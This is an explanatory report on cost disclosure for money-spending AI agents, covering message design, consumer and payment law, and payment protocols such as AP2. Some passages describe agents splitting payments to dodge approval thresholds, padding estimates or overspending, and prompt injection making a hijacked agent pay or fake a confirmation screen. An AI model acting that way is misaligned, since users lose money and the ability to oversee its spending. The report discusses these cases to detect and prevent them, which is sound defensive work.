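One cheaper option is usually enough, though the evidence that too much choice stops people from choosing is mixed. A 2010 review by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues covered 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. In an earlier study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24.

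A longer list of options may make the user skip the worst case, which is a better reason to keep the list short than the time it takes to read. If one user in 20 would take a second option that saves $20, showing it has an expected value of $1, while reading it takes only $0.08 of the user's time. Further options can go behind a "More options" button.

### What happens if the user doesn't answer

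By default, the agent should spend nothing, because people tend to stay with whatever happens automatically. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired the year before. If an agent made a purchase whenever a countdown ran out, it would treat many users who were away from their desks as having approved.

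When waiting would be expensive, the agent can place a free hold or make a refundable booking, if the user has authorised that. It can also ask at the start of the task what to do if the user is unreachable.

### A model disclosure

Suppose an agent plans to rent four servers to sort a user's survey photos. It has records of 20 similar jobs, three of which failed. All the figures in this example are invented.

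> **Spend about $210 on servers to sort your photos?**
>
> About four in five similar jobs cost $150 to $340. 3 of the last 20 produced nothing usable. Worst case: you pay the $400 cap and get nothing. Cheaper: spare servers, about $80, finishing tomorrow at noon instead of tonight. I'll stop and ask again at $340. Nothing starts until you answer.
>
> *Rent now · Use spare servers · Cancel*

This disclosure is 67 words long, including the buttons, and takes about 17 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. The price comes third in the heading, so users who read only the heading still see it.

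The $60 between the stopping point and the cap allows for late charges and for an agent that fails to stop. If the job also took up strangers' time, the agent would have to add a line about that and could shorten the others.

### A poor version

The same job could produce this message:

> You have $2,000 available. This task needs 4 instances at $5.90/hr each and 41.7M tokens. Estimated cost: $212.40. Failure is possible but unlikely. Premium run: $389. Starting in 10 seconds.
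>
> *Continue*

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "$2,000 available" | Sets a high anchor before the user sees the cost |
| "$5.90/hr each and 41.7M tokens" | Leaves the user to work out the total without knowing the hours or the token price |
| "Estimated cost: $212.40" | Gives no range and looks like a quote |
| "Possible but unlikely" | Could mean almost any chance below one half |
| "Premium run: $389" | Offers a dearer option with no stated benefit, and no cheaper one |
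| "Starting in 10 seconds" | Treats silence as consent and allows too little time to compare options |
| "Continue" | Names neither the action nor the amount |

The total is also wrong because it leaves out the tokens. The four servers alone cost $212.40 for nine hours at $5.90 an hour each. At GPT-5's input prices, the tokens would add between $5 and $52, depending on how much of the text was cached. The user also can't tell when the agent would stop or ask again.

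*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus among products that ask for permission with almost no context. Prompts that explain too little contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 to approval prompts that didn't make the effect of a command clear.

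### Signs of a failing disclosure

A well-worded message can still mislead, so developers should record the range, the final cost, the options shown and how long the user took to answer. Jørgensen and colleagues' measures for software estimates suit agents well. They include how often the range contains the actual figure, how wide the range is and where in the range the actual figure falls. The table compares four possible ranges with the 20 past jobs.

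| Range shown | Jobs below | Jobs inside | Jobs above | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 to $12.40 | 1 | 18 | 1 | None |
| $6 to $20 | 13 | 7 | 0 | Padded |
| $1 to $50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Too wide to use |
| $4 to $6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | Too narrow |

Padding an estimate makes the final cost look like a bargain, as when a user expects to pay $13 and pays $5. It also hides waste, because an agent that quotes $6 to $20 can spend $10 on a job that should cost $5 and still stay within its estimate. Padding shows up in the records when many jobs cost less than the lower figure and almost none cost more than the upper one. This pattern doesn't prove that the padding was deliberate, since the newest models also overestimate how long their work will take. Recalculating the range from past costs fixes the padding whether or not it was deliberate.

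**Ranges too wide to use.** If an agent's "80%" ranges contain the actual cost in all 20 of 20 jobs, they are probably too wide, because ranges with true 80% coverage would do that only about once in 87 sets of 20 jobs. The developer can compare the agent's ranges with ones built directly from past costs. If the agent's ranges are wider and contain no more than 80% of the actual costs, its inspection of the task is adding nothing.

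**Split costs.** If an agent has to ask before spending more than $25, it can pay a $90 bill in four parts of $22.50. It might do this without intending to deceive, for instance because its training rewarded finishing without interruptions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that judging an action may require information from outside it. The records would show many payments just below $25, often to the same seller within minutes, and few just above it. Users' refusals also reduce the number of completed payments above the limit, so developers should count proposed payments too. Applying the threshold to total spending by task and seller catches most splitting.

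A **decoy** is an option that few people choose but that makes another look better. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely described a test with subscriptions to *The Economist*. When students chose between online access for $59 and print plus online for $125, 32% took the more expensive option. When he added print alone for $125, nobody chose it, but the share taking print plus online rose to 84%. Later studies found weaker effects when people saw pictures or descriptions instead of numbers, but a cost disclosure consists largely of numbers.

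An agent's decoy would be an alternative that users almost never accept and that is worse than the main option in both price and quality. Low acceptance alone isn't enough to identify a decoy, since a genuine option may suit few people. The developer can test the alternative by hiding it from a random half of users. If those users choose the main option less often than the rest, the alternative was probably steering people toward it.

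A user who approves within two seconds has time to read only about eight words, so they can't have read about the worst case or the cheaper option. A single fast approval may come from someone who runs the same job every week. It is more worrying if users spend two seconds on both $12 and $340 jobs and approve nearly all of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

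Making every prompt slower to dismiss would slow down careful users too, so it is better to send fewer prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do. Similarly, a small prepaid budget could let an agent spend money without asking each time, while limiting how much the user could lose.

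## Checking what the law requires before an agent pays

Consumer law already requires disclosure of the price, which is one part of a good disclosure. But the duty falls on the seller, and legislators wrote most of these rules for a person looking at a screen.

### Price rules in the EU

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) covers most online purchases by people buying for private purposes. Before the customer commits, the seller must state the total price, including taxes and delivery. If the price can't reasonably be calculated in advance, the seller may instead explain the method of calculation. A seller who doesn't mention an extra charge can't collect it.

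The exception matters for agents because it fits metered services. A consumer service that charged the DevOps Agent's $0.0083 a second could meet the duty by stating that rate, but the customer still wouldn't know whether to expect a bill of $10 or $37. The directive doesn't require the seller to give the forecast the customer needs, or to mention the chance of failure or a cheaper option.

The directive also requires the seller to show the product's main features, the total price and the length of the contract directly before the customer orders. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, or the order doesn't bind the customer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a hotel demanded €2,240 in cancellation fees from a guest who had clicked "complete booking" on Booking.com and never arrived. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count,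 whatever the rest of the page makes clear, so a button that reads "Continue" would almost certainly fail. It left a German court to decide whether "complete booking" implies payment.

In *Conny* (2024), the Court extended the rule. Conny helps German tenants recover excess rent and charges a share of the savings if it succeeds. A tenant had signed up through a button that didn't mention payment, and the landlords argued that the contract was therefore invalid. The Court ruled that the seller must label the button properly even when the customer owes money only if a later condition is met.

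A company that charges only for an agent's finished results is in much the same position as Conny, because the user owes nothing when they click. The reasoning probably also covers a button that starts a metered job, though the Court didn't consider one. If clicking "Yes" under "Start the investigation?" creates the contract, an EU consumer might not have to pay for the investigation. But if the consumer already has an account with usage charges, the click may not count as a new order, in which case the button rule wouldn't protect them.

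EU customers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Suppose one user in 50 would object to a $60 jacket that costs $6 to return. The expected loss is $0.12, less than the $0.17 cost of a question, so under the threshold rule the agent can buy the jacket and report the purchase. Without the right to cancel, the expected loss would be $1.20 and the agent should ask. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for specific dates or event tickets, which are among the things people most often want agents to book.

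### Price rules in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees took effect on 12 May 2025. It requires businesses that show a price to show the total, including mandatory fees, more prominently than most other pricing information. They may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first but must state them before the customer agrees to pay. The rule forbids showing mandatory fees late, a practice that raised spending at StubHub.

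The FTC's final rule applies only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, although the 2023 draft covered almost the whole economy. An agent should therefore find the full price on the first page when it books a hotel room for a user in Chicago, but it has no such guarantee when it buys database calls or rents a server. Airlines have had their own full-fare rule since 2012, and California has generally banned advertised prices that leave out mandatory fees since July 2024. For other purchases, the FTC can still act against deceptive pricing, but it has to show in each case that the seller misled people.

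Even if the seller is in a country with price rules, an agent shouldn't assume that the first price it finds is the total. It should go as far through the checkout as it can without committing to the purchase, then report the total it finds there.

### Who has been informed when an agent reads the price

Suppose an agent opens a hotel's checkout page, reads "€600, no refunds" and clicks a correctly worded button. The hotel has done everything the directive requires, but the user hasn't seen the price or the refund terms. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that EU consumer law is based on the assumption that the buyer is human. The directive requires the consumer to explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do so for them.

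Either answer causes problems. If the agent's click counts, the user owes €600 under terms they never saw. If it doesn't, the order doesn't bind the user, who could back out of any purchase they regret, even one the agent made exactly as instructed. That would give hotels a good reason to block agents.

Letting the agent's click count seems better, provided that someone other than the hotel must inform the user. The hotel can't know what the agent passes on, but the company that provides the agent can control it. The law on human agents is similar. A person who sends an assistant to buy something generally can't claim not to know what the assistant learned while buying it, and in return the assistant has a duty to report back. Software can't owe that duty, so the law would have to impose it on the provider.

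When programs deal with each other directly, there may be no button to label. Busch calls compliance with screen-based rules structurally impossible in such cases. Rules about prominence also lose much of their purpose, since an agent can read the fine print as easily as the headline. The user's attention is still limited, so the agent has to pick out the fee that matters.

EU law protects consumers from dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure people), but Busch finds no equivalent protection for the agents acting on their behalf. An "Overall Pick" badge swayed the models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, and a seller could put a false one in text that only software reads. The user would pay too much without seeing the deception, and it is unclear whether a court would find that the seller had misled a consumer.

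### Contracts made by software in US law

US law is clearer on whether the contract is valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms, so a user can't get out of a purchase merely by showing that nobody read the terms.

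Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by agreement.

The wording protects the person on the other side of the software, which is often not the agent's user.

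| Mistake | Right to undo it under section 10 |
|---|---|
| A shopper types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no review page | Yes |
| The shopper makes the same error but a review page shows "100" | No |
| The shopper's own agent orders 100 instead of 10 | Probably not |
| Someone selling a used bicycle types $40 instead of $400, and a buyer's agent accepts at once | Yes, if the agent gave the seller no chance to correct it |

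In the third case, the individual made no error in dealing with the shop's software. The user might argue that the shop should have offered a chance to correct the order, but a shop with a review page already gave the agent that chance. Any second look therefore has to come from the user's own side, as a disclosure before the order. The bicycle case gives developers a reason to add a confirmation step for outsiders too, since a bargain the seller can cancel isn't worth much to the user.

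A user whose agent makes an error can still rely on the general law of mistake. US courts may cancel a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken side bore the risk. A shop that gets an order for 400 kettles from a private address has reason to suspect an error, but a hotel that sells a $600 room can't know that the user hoped to spend $450. So the law of mistake is more likely to help with absurd orders than with ordinary overspending, which is probably much more common.

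### When a payment counts as unauthorised

Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, a bank usually doesn't have to refund a purchase that a user's agent made against instructions, though the user may expect it to. The rule limits a consumer's loss when a transfer is unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50.

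That definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary on the rule, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

Suppose a user gives an agent a debit card and tells it to spend no more than $100, and the agent spends $900. If the same reasoning applies, the user bears all $900. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent doesn't qualify. A bank could say that the user made the payment with a tool, or that the company running the agent made it with a card the user had handed over. The payment probably counts as authorised either way, so a limit that exists only in the conversation with the agent gives the user no claim against the bank.

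Credit cards have a separate rule that caps liability for unauthorised use at $50. But a charge isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a user whose agent holds the card and overspends would probably be liable there too. The same goes for cloud charges. The DN42 user had given the agent a working AWS key, so the $6,531.30 charge would almost certainly have counted as authorised under these rules. AWS took $4,637.30 off the bill, which looks more like goodwill than a legal obligation.

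Prompt injection is a harder case. If hidden instructions make the agent reveal the card number and a thief uses it, the payment looks like ordinary fraud, which the rule covers. If the instructions make the agent send the payment itself, the thief never holds the card, and the bank can point out that the user gave it to the agent. The user has the better argument in principle, because they gave the attacker no authority and got nothing in return, but they might still lose.

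A user who stops trusting an agent should switch it off and also tell the bank. Until the bank receives that notice, it can treat further payments as authorised.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

*ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* proposes duties for the agent's provider. The European Law Institute developed it in a project that ran from March 2022 to February 2025. The rules have no legal force, but legislators can copy them. They cover the design of assistants, the contract between the consumer and the supplier, the contracts that assistants conclude, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The duties vary with the size of the business.

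Under the two design rules that bear directly on cost, consumers should be able to set limits on what the assistant does, such as a maximum price, and to prevent a contract before the assistant concludes it. Consumers can't prevent a contract unless they know it is coming, so in practice the second rule requires some notice before the assistant commits. The supplier must also disclose conflicts of interest, which would include a commission from a seller.

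By default, an assistant's actions count as those of the consumer who uses it, even when the result is unexpected. If it books a €600 room when the consumer expected to pay €450, the consumer generally owes the hotel €600 and has to seek a remedy from the assistant's supplier. This makes sense because the supplier can test and fix the assistant and the hotel can't. But the consumer may struggle to prove that the assistant was defective if it merely chose badly. The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting has an exception similar to the US law of mistake. The other party can't rely on an action that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

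Busch helped lead the institute's project, so his CERRE paper and the model rules aren't independent support for each other.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that would put some of these ideas into force. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), numbered COM(2026) 1100, would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation that applies directly. Each of the 27 member states has turned the directive into its own national law. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025) lists software that makes contracts among the key issues in the Commission's earlier review of consumer law.

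Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the act's provisions on agents. Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. Before a purchase, Article 26 would require three things of businesses that make such systems available to consumers, whether the system is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops.

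- On first use, the consumer must expressly choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. They can change this choice at any time.
- Where the consumer has chosen confirmation, the agent must present key pre-contractual information before they commit.
- If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing the contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting they chose.

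The table applies these rules to a consumer whose criterion, where there is one, is a maximum price of €100.

| Setting | €80 headphones | €600 hotel room | €80 headphones, with a commission for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Ask | Ask | Disclose and ask |
| Confirm above €100 | Buy | Ask | Disclose and ask |
| Confirm nothing | Buy | Buy | Disclose and ask |

The first two requirements resemble the mix of fixed limits and case-by-case judgement that suits most users. But a price limit on each contract doesn't stop small purchases from adding up, so the user would also need to limit total spending.

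A consumer who chooses not to confirm any purchases also gives up most of the key information, because the duty to show it depends on a confirmation step. According to Legal 500, the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the proposal) state that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, even under full autonomy, so the right to cancel within 14 days would still apply.

The rule on conflicts is the most demanding. William Fry describes it as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, because an agent funded by subscriptions may buy without asking the user, while one funded by commissions must stop and ask before every purchase. The extra prompts would take an occasional shopper little time, and the provider could avoid them by refusing commissions, which the rule is presumably meant in part to encourage.

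Disclosing a conflict of interest may not improve the user's choice much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. A language model may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but the company that tunes it could. So the agent should also show the cheapest suitable option next to the commission.

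Article 26 wouldn't cover all spending. It excludes financial services, which in EU law normally include insurance, so in Yan's experiment it would cover the unrequested $25 lounge pass but not the $12 travel insurance. It also wouldn't cover OpenAI's example of a business trip, because the traveller isn't buying for private purposes. If someone assembles their own agent from free software, there may be no provider to carry out the duties. And because Article 26 concerns the conclusion of contracts, it probably wouldn't reach usage charges that build up under a cloud account the consumer already has, so a provider could comply fully and still leave a user with a bill like the one in the DN42 case.

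Article 27 would ease the duty to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. This is reasonable if it means a shop's software doesn't have to format a page that no person will read. But the user's agent can pass on only the information it receives, so the change would be harmful if the agent received less.

None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, a period the post describes as short for redesigning so many interfaces. A breach of the new chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission, in cases it handles itself, could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

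### What critics say about the proposal

Most of the early criticism is about other parts of the proposal, such as addictive design, but some of it also applies to agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis. She mainly objects that the law relies too much on people to protect themselves. She fears that switches for turning off addictive features will end up like cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that the public blamed the law.

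Article 26 also starts by having users choose settings on first use, before they know how often the agent makes mistakes. But in Yan's experiment, most people who set their own rules chose cautious ones and then approved the unrequested purchases anyway, so the weak point may be the confirmation prompt rather than the choice of settings.

*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out an objection from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, that too many regulators would oversee AI agents: data protection, consumer protection and market surveillance authorities, at both national and EU level. This is a fair concern for a product that handles personal data, makes decisions and spends money in one step. It supports naming a lead authority, but has little bearing on whether users should see the price.

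Retailers' associations want the EU to enforce its existing rules first. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three of them complain about complex rules and high compliance costs, though not specifically for agents. A settings screen and a price summary would cost little compared with building a shopping agent. The conflict rule could cost a shop more, because the recitals give a merchant's preference for certain products as an example of a conflict. A shop's own assistant might therefore have to ask about nearly everything it proposes.

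Other commentators are more favourable or still undecided. The consumer organisation BEUC supported the proposal the day before it was published, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, see the proposal as an important adaptation to changing markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers who use agents well enough.

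The proposal covers only part of what Busch had asked for. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes an earlier paper in which he called for standard interfaces that would let agents buy, cancel and withdraw, with confirmation built in. In the CERRE paper, he extends this to what he calls compliance by protocol, in which the technical standards for agents' purchases would carry the required information, the user's consent and a route to redress. He also asks legislators to settle who is liable when an agent buys the wrong product, since existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the seller should share the loss.

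Busch accepts that lawmakers who act early could misjudge a technology that is still changing, but he thinks acting too late is now the greater risk. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant, which made intervention difficult and costly. He cites some estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. His argument is strongest for simple duties such as showing the total price, which would be useful however agents develop. Detailed rules about settings screens could become outdated.

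### Guidance in the UK and a bill in the US

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires sellers to include mandatory fees in the price from the first invitation to buy. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces it, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In its 2026 guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct as they would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop is therefore responsible if its sales agent quotes £80 and leaves out a compulsory £9 fee. The guidance is less helpful to a user whose own agent misreads a correct price.

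The main US bill on shopping agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, it would require certain platforms to let a consumer's authorised agent use them on the same terms as the consumer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court took a similar view of an existing computer crime law. According to Legal 500, the court lifted a temporary ban that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent because, on the evidence so far, the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems. Access affects the quality of a disclosure because an agent that is shut out of many shops can't tell its user which one is cheapest.

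### Who owes which duty

None of these rules requires anyone to estimate how much of outsiders' time an agent will take. The European Law Institute's rules on liability to third parties come closest, but courts rarely award compensation for a few minutes spent reading an email. In the table, "compute charges" means metered charges for an agent's own computation or for servers it rents.

| Duty | Who owes it | Purchases | Compute charges | Third-party time |
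|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the total price or how it is calculated (EU directive) | Seller | Yes, for consumers | Yes, but a rate is enough | No |
| Label the button with the obligation to pay (EU directive) | Seller | Yes, for consumers | If the click creates a contract | No |
| Show the total with mandatory fees (FTC rule) | Seller | Only event tickets and short-term lodging | No | No |
| Offer a chance to correct errors, or let the individual cancel (UETA) | Whoever uses the electronic agent | Yes, for individuals dealing with that agent | Same as for purchases | No |
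| Limit the consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers (Regulation E) | Bank | Rarely, if the user gave the agent the card | Same as for purchases | No |
| Allow limits and a veto, disclose conflicts (European Law Institute, not law) | Supplier of the assistant | Yes, for consumers | If the assistant concludes a new contract | Only through liability to third parties |
| Offer a choice of confirmation, show key information, disclose conflicts (Digital Fairness Act, proposal) | Provider of the agent | Yes, for consumers, except financial services | Probably not under an existing account | No |

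## Tying approval to payment

A spending limit that exists only in a conversation does little good if the agent ignores it. Payment protocols, the rules by which shops, wallets and banks exchange payment messages, can let someone other than the agent check the limit. Many people are still wary of letting agents pay. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

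The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created, records consent in mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

### Five roles in AP2

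AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, though one company can play several of them.

| Role | Job | In a hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds the product, assembles the basket and makes the purchase | The user's AI agent |
| Merchant | Supplies the basket and checks that the agent may buy it | The hotel |
| Credential Provider | Holds the payment details and releases them only for an authorised payment | A digital wallet |
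| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment and checks that it belongs to this basket | The hotel's card processor |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and gets their consent | A confirmation screen in the wallet app |

The Trusted Surface must run on ordinary code. In the other roles, a language model may handle the communication, but ordinary code must do the checks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent that drew its own confirmation screen could show the user $120 and get a signature for $1,200.

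### Two mandates and one hash

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method, and goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. This split lets the wallet approve a payment without learning which room the user booked.

A hash ties the two mandates to one basket. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The merchant signs a file listing the items and the total, and both mandates contain that file's hash. If the hotel later raises the price from $395 to $415, or replaces the sea-view room with one overlooking the car park, the new file's hash won't match the one the user approved, and the payment processor should refuse the payment.

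### When the user approves the final basket

AP2 calls this flow "human present".

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant returns a signed file with the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays them. The user consents, for instance with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs both.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number and has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.
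5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the basket and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the payment token carries the same hash.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The user sees the exact price before the commitment point, which is better than any forecast. But by then the agent has already settled on one room, much as StubHub customers learned about the fee only at checkout. AP2's documentation says the agent should pass on the merchant's offers, including upsells, but has no similar provision for a cheaper room at another hotel.

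### When the user approves limits and leaves

In AP2's "human not present" flow, the user signs a set of constraints and the agent later signs the purchase. In one example, the user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000.

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts "open" mandates that contain the constraints.
2. The user approves them on the Trusted Surface, which signs them. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so other software can't use them.
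3. The user leaves. The agent finds a basket that seems to fit, and the merchant signs the file.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key.
5. The wallet and the merchant each receive an open and a closed mandate and check the purchase against every constraint. The payment then proceeds as before.

The defined constraints cover the amount, merchants, items, payment method and date, plus repeat purchases and a total budget for them. None covers distance from the stage or whether a purchase can be refunded. The user could list only refundable rooms as acceptable items, but somebody has to find those rooms first. A merchant who isn't sure that a basket meets the user's needs can require the user to come back and confirm it.

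AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase of $199 sneakers, the user's limit is $200 and the mandate lasts one hour.

Developers can easily get the units of a spending limit wrong. The amount constraint takes whole cents, so a $400 limit is 40000, although one example in the documentation uses 100.50. The budget constraint accepts any number, and its example uses 1000.00 without naming a unit. A developer who copied 40000 into the budget constraint might authorise $40,000. The Trusted Surface should therefore show the limit in dollars, as the checking software will interpret it.

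Older accounts describe different mandates. An earlier version of AP2's home page has an Intent Mandate for the user's conditions and a Cart Mandate for approval of a specific basket. These roughly correspond to the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The old Payment Mandate was mainly used to tell the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

### A $395 room under a $400 limit

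Suppose an agent forecasts that a hotel room will cost $310 to $380. The user signs a $400 limit to leave some slack, approves a list of hotels and rooms, and goes to bed. The agent then finds a listed room for $395.

| Check | Who makes it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Wallet | 39,500 cents is no more than 40,000 | Pass |
| Hotel | Hotel | It is on the user's list | Pass |
| Room | Hotel | It is on the user's list | Pass |
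| Basket | Hotel and payment processor | The hash matches | Pass |
| Forecast | Nobody | $310 to $380 | No check |

The booking goes through, and the user pays $15 more than the agent forecast. It would also go through if the agent had forecast $150 to $200 and the overrun were $195, because AP2 enforces the cap but has no record of the estimate. The max_cost field in OpenAI's Model Spec has the same gap, but AP2 has the advantage that companies other than the agent's provider do the checking.

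The gap also affects later audits. The mandates show a $400 limit and a $395 price, which looks like careful budgeting, but they omit the agent's estimated cost range. An auditor with 10,000 such mandates couldn't work out how often the true cost fell within the agent's range. The developer has to store the ranges separately, ideally next to the hash of the basket.

According to AP2's documentation, an agent can buy the wrong thing within its limits, but the constraints still cap the worst-case loss. This is mostly right. However, the amount constraint applies to each payment, so an agent that managed to book two $395 rooms under one mandate would spend $790. AP2 forbids this and relies largely on the agent's own software to prevent it, because wallets and card networks are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping purchases.

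The simplest remedy is to sign a limit of $380 instead of $400. The $395 room then fails the check and the agent needs a new approval, but a sleeping user could lose a room they would gladly have taken for another $15. The amount constraint also has an optional minimum. A developer shouldn't set it to the lower end of the forecast, because the wallet would then reject a cheaper room at $290.

### Adding a "tell me above $380" rule

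AP2 lets developers define new constraints. They have to give each one a unique name, a list of fields and a method of evaluation. A constraint for the hotel could look like this (the name and fields are invented):

```json
{
  "type": "com.example.ask_above_estimate",
  "currency": "USD",
  "expected_min": 31000,
  "expected_max": 38000
}
```

The wallet would accept any price up to $380. Between $380 and $400, it would return the error `unresolved_constraint`, which AP2 already provides to bring the user back to approve the final basket. The user would then see something like "This room costs $395, which is $15 more than I expected. Book it?" Above $400, the ordinary amount constraint would block the payment.

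The new constraint belongs in the Payment Mandate, because a hotel doesn't need to know what the user expected to pay. In AP2 the hotel signs its price before it receives any mandate, so it can't raise that price to match the limit. A hotel that processes its own payments could still see the limit and record it for the next booking.

Adoption is the main obstacle. AP2 requires software to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. This is a safe default, but a wallet that didn't support the new rule would also refuse a $320 room, and the user would have to confirm every purchase.

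Until enough wallets support the rule, the agent's provider can enforce it alone. Ordinary code would hold the agent's key and would not sign payments above $380 without the user's approval. AP2 suggests a similar arrangement for preventing duplicate purchases. The provider can do this without anyone else's cooperation, but no other party checks that the limit is enforced. Provider enforcement is also the only option for a user who wants to be notified rather than asked, because a constraint can only pass or fail and can't also send a notice. A notice is enough if the room is refundable and the user will read it in time to cancel.

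The forecast could also go on the confirmation screen. AP2's sample screen has a title, a price table and a footer, and the footer could hold a forecast such as "Expected $310 to $380, free cancellation until Friday". In that sample, the user signs the screen's data along with the mandates, so the forecast would stay in the record.

The footer is a weak point if the agent can write it. The merchant's signature covers only the price, and nothing verifies the forecast, so a hijacked agent could add "usual price $600" to make $395 look cheap. Software outside the model should therefore fill in the range from past costs.

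### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* introduces an open standard that Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* dates the current stable revision to 17 April 2026 and describes the standard as the specification behind buying in ChatGPT.

After the user approves a purchase, the AI platform sends the card details to the shop's payment provider with an "allowance" that limits how they can be used. The provider returns a single-use payment token and enforces the limits. In the sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance is $100 for one shop and one checkout session, with an expiry date.

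If the platform sets the allowance to the exact total, the payment token for a $395 room is capped at $395, whereas AP2's absent user had signed for a cap of $400. The allowance has no field for an estimate or a cheaper option. A platform could store "expected $310 to $380" in the request's general notes field, but no payment provider would act on it.

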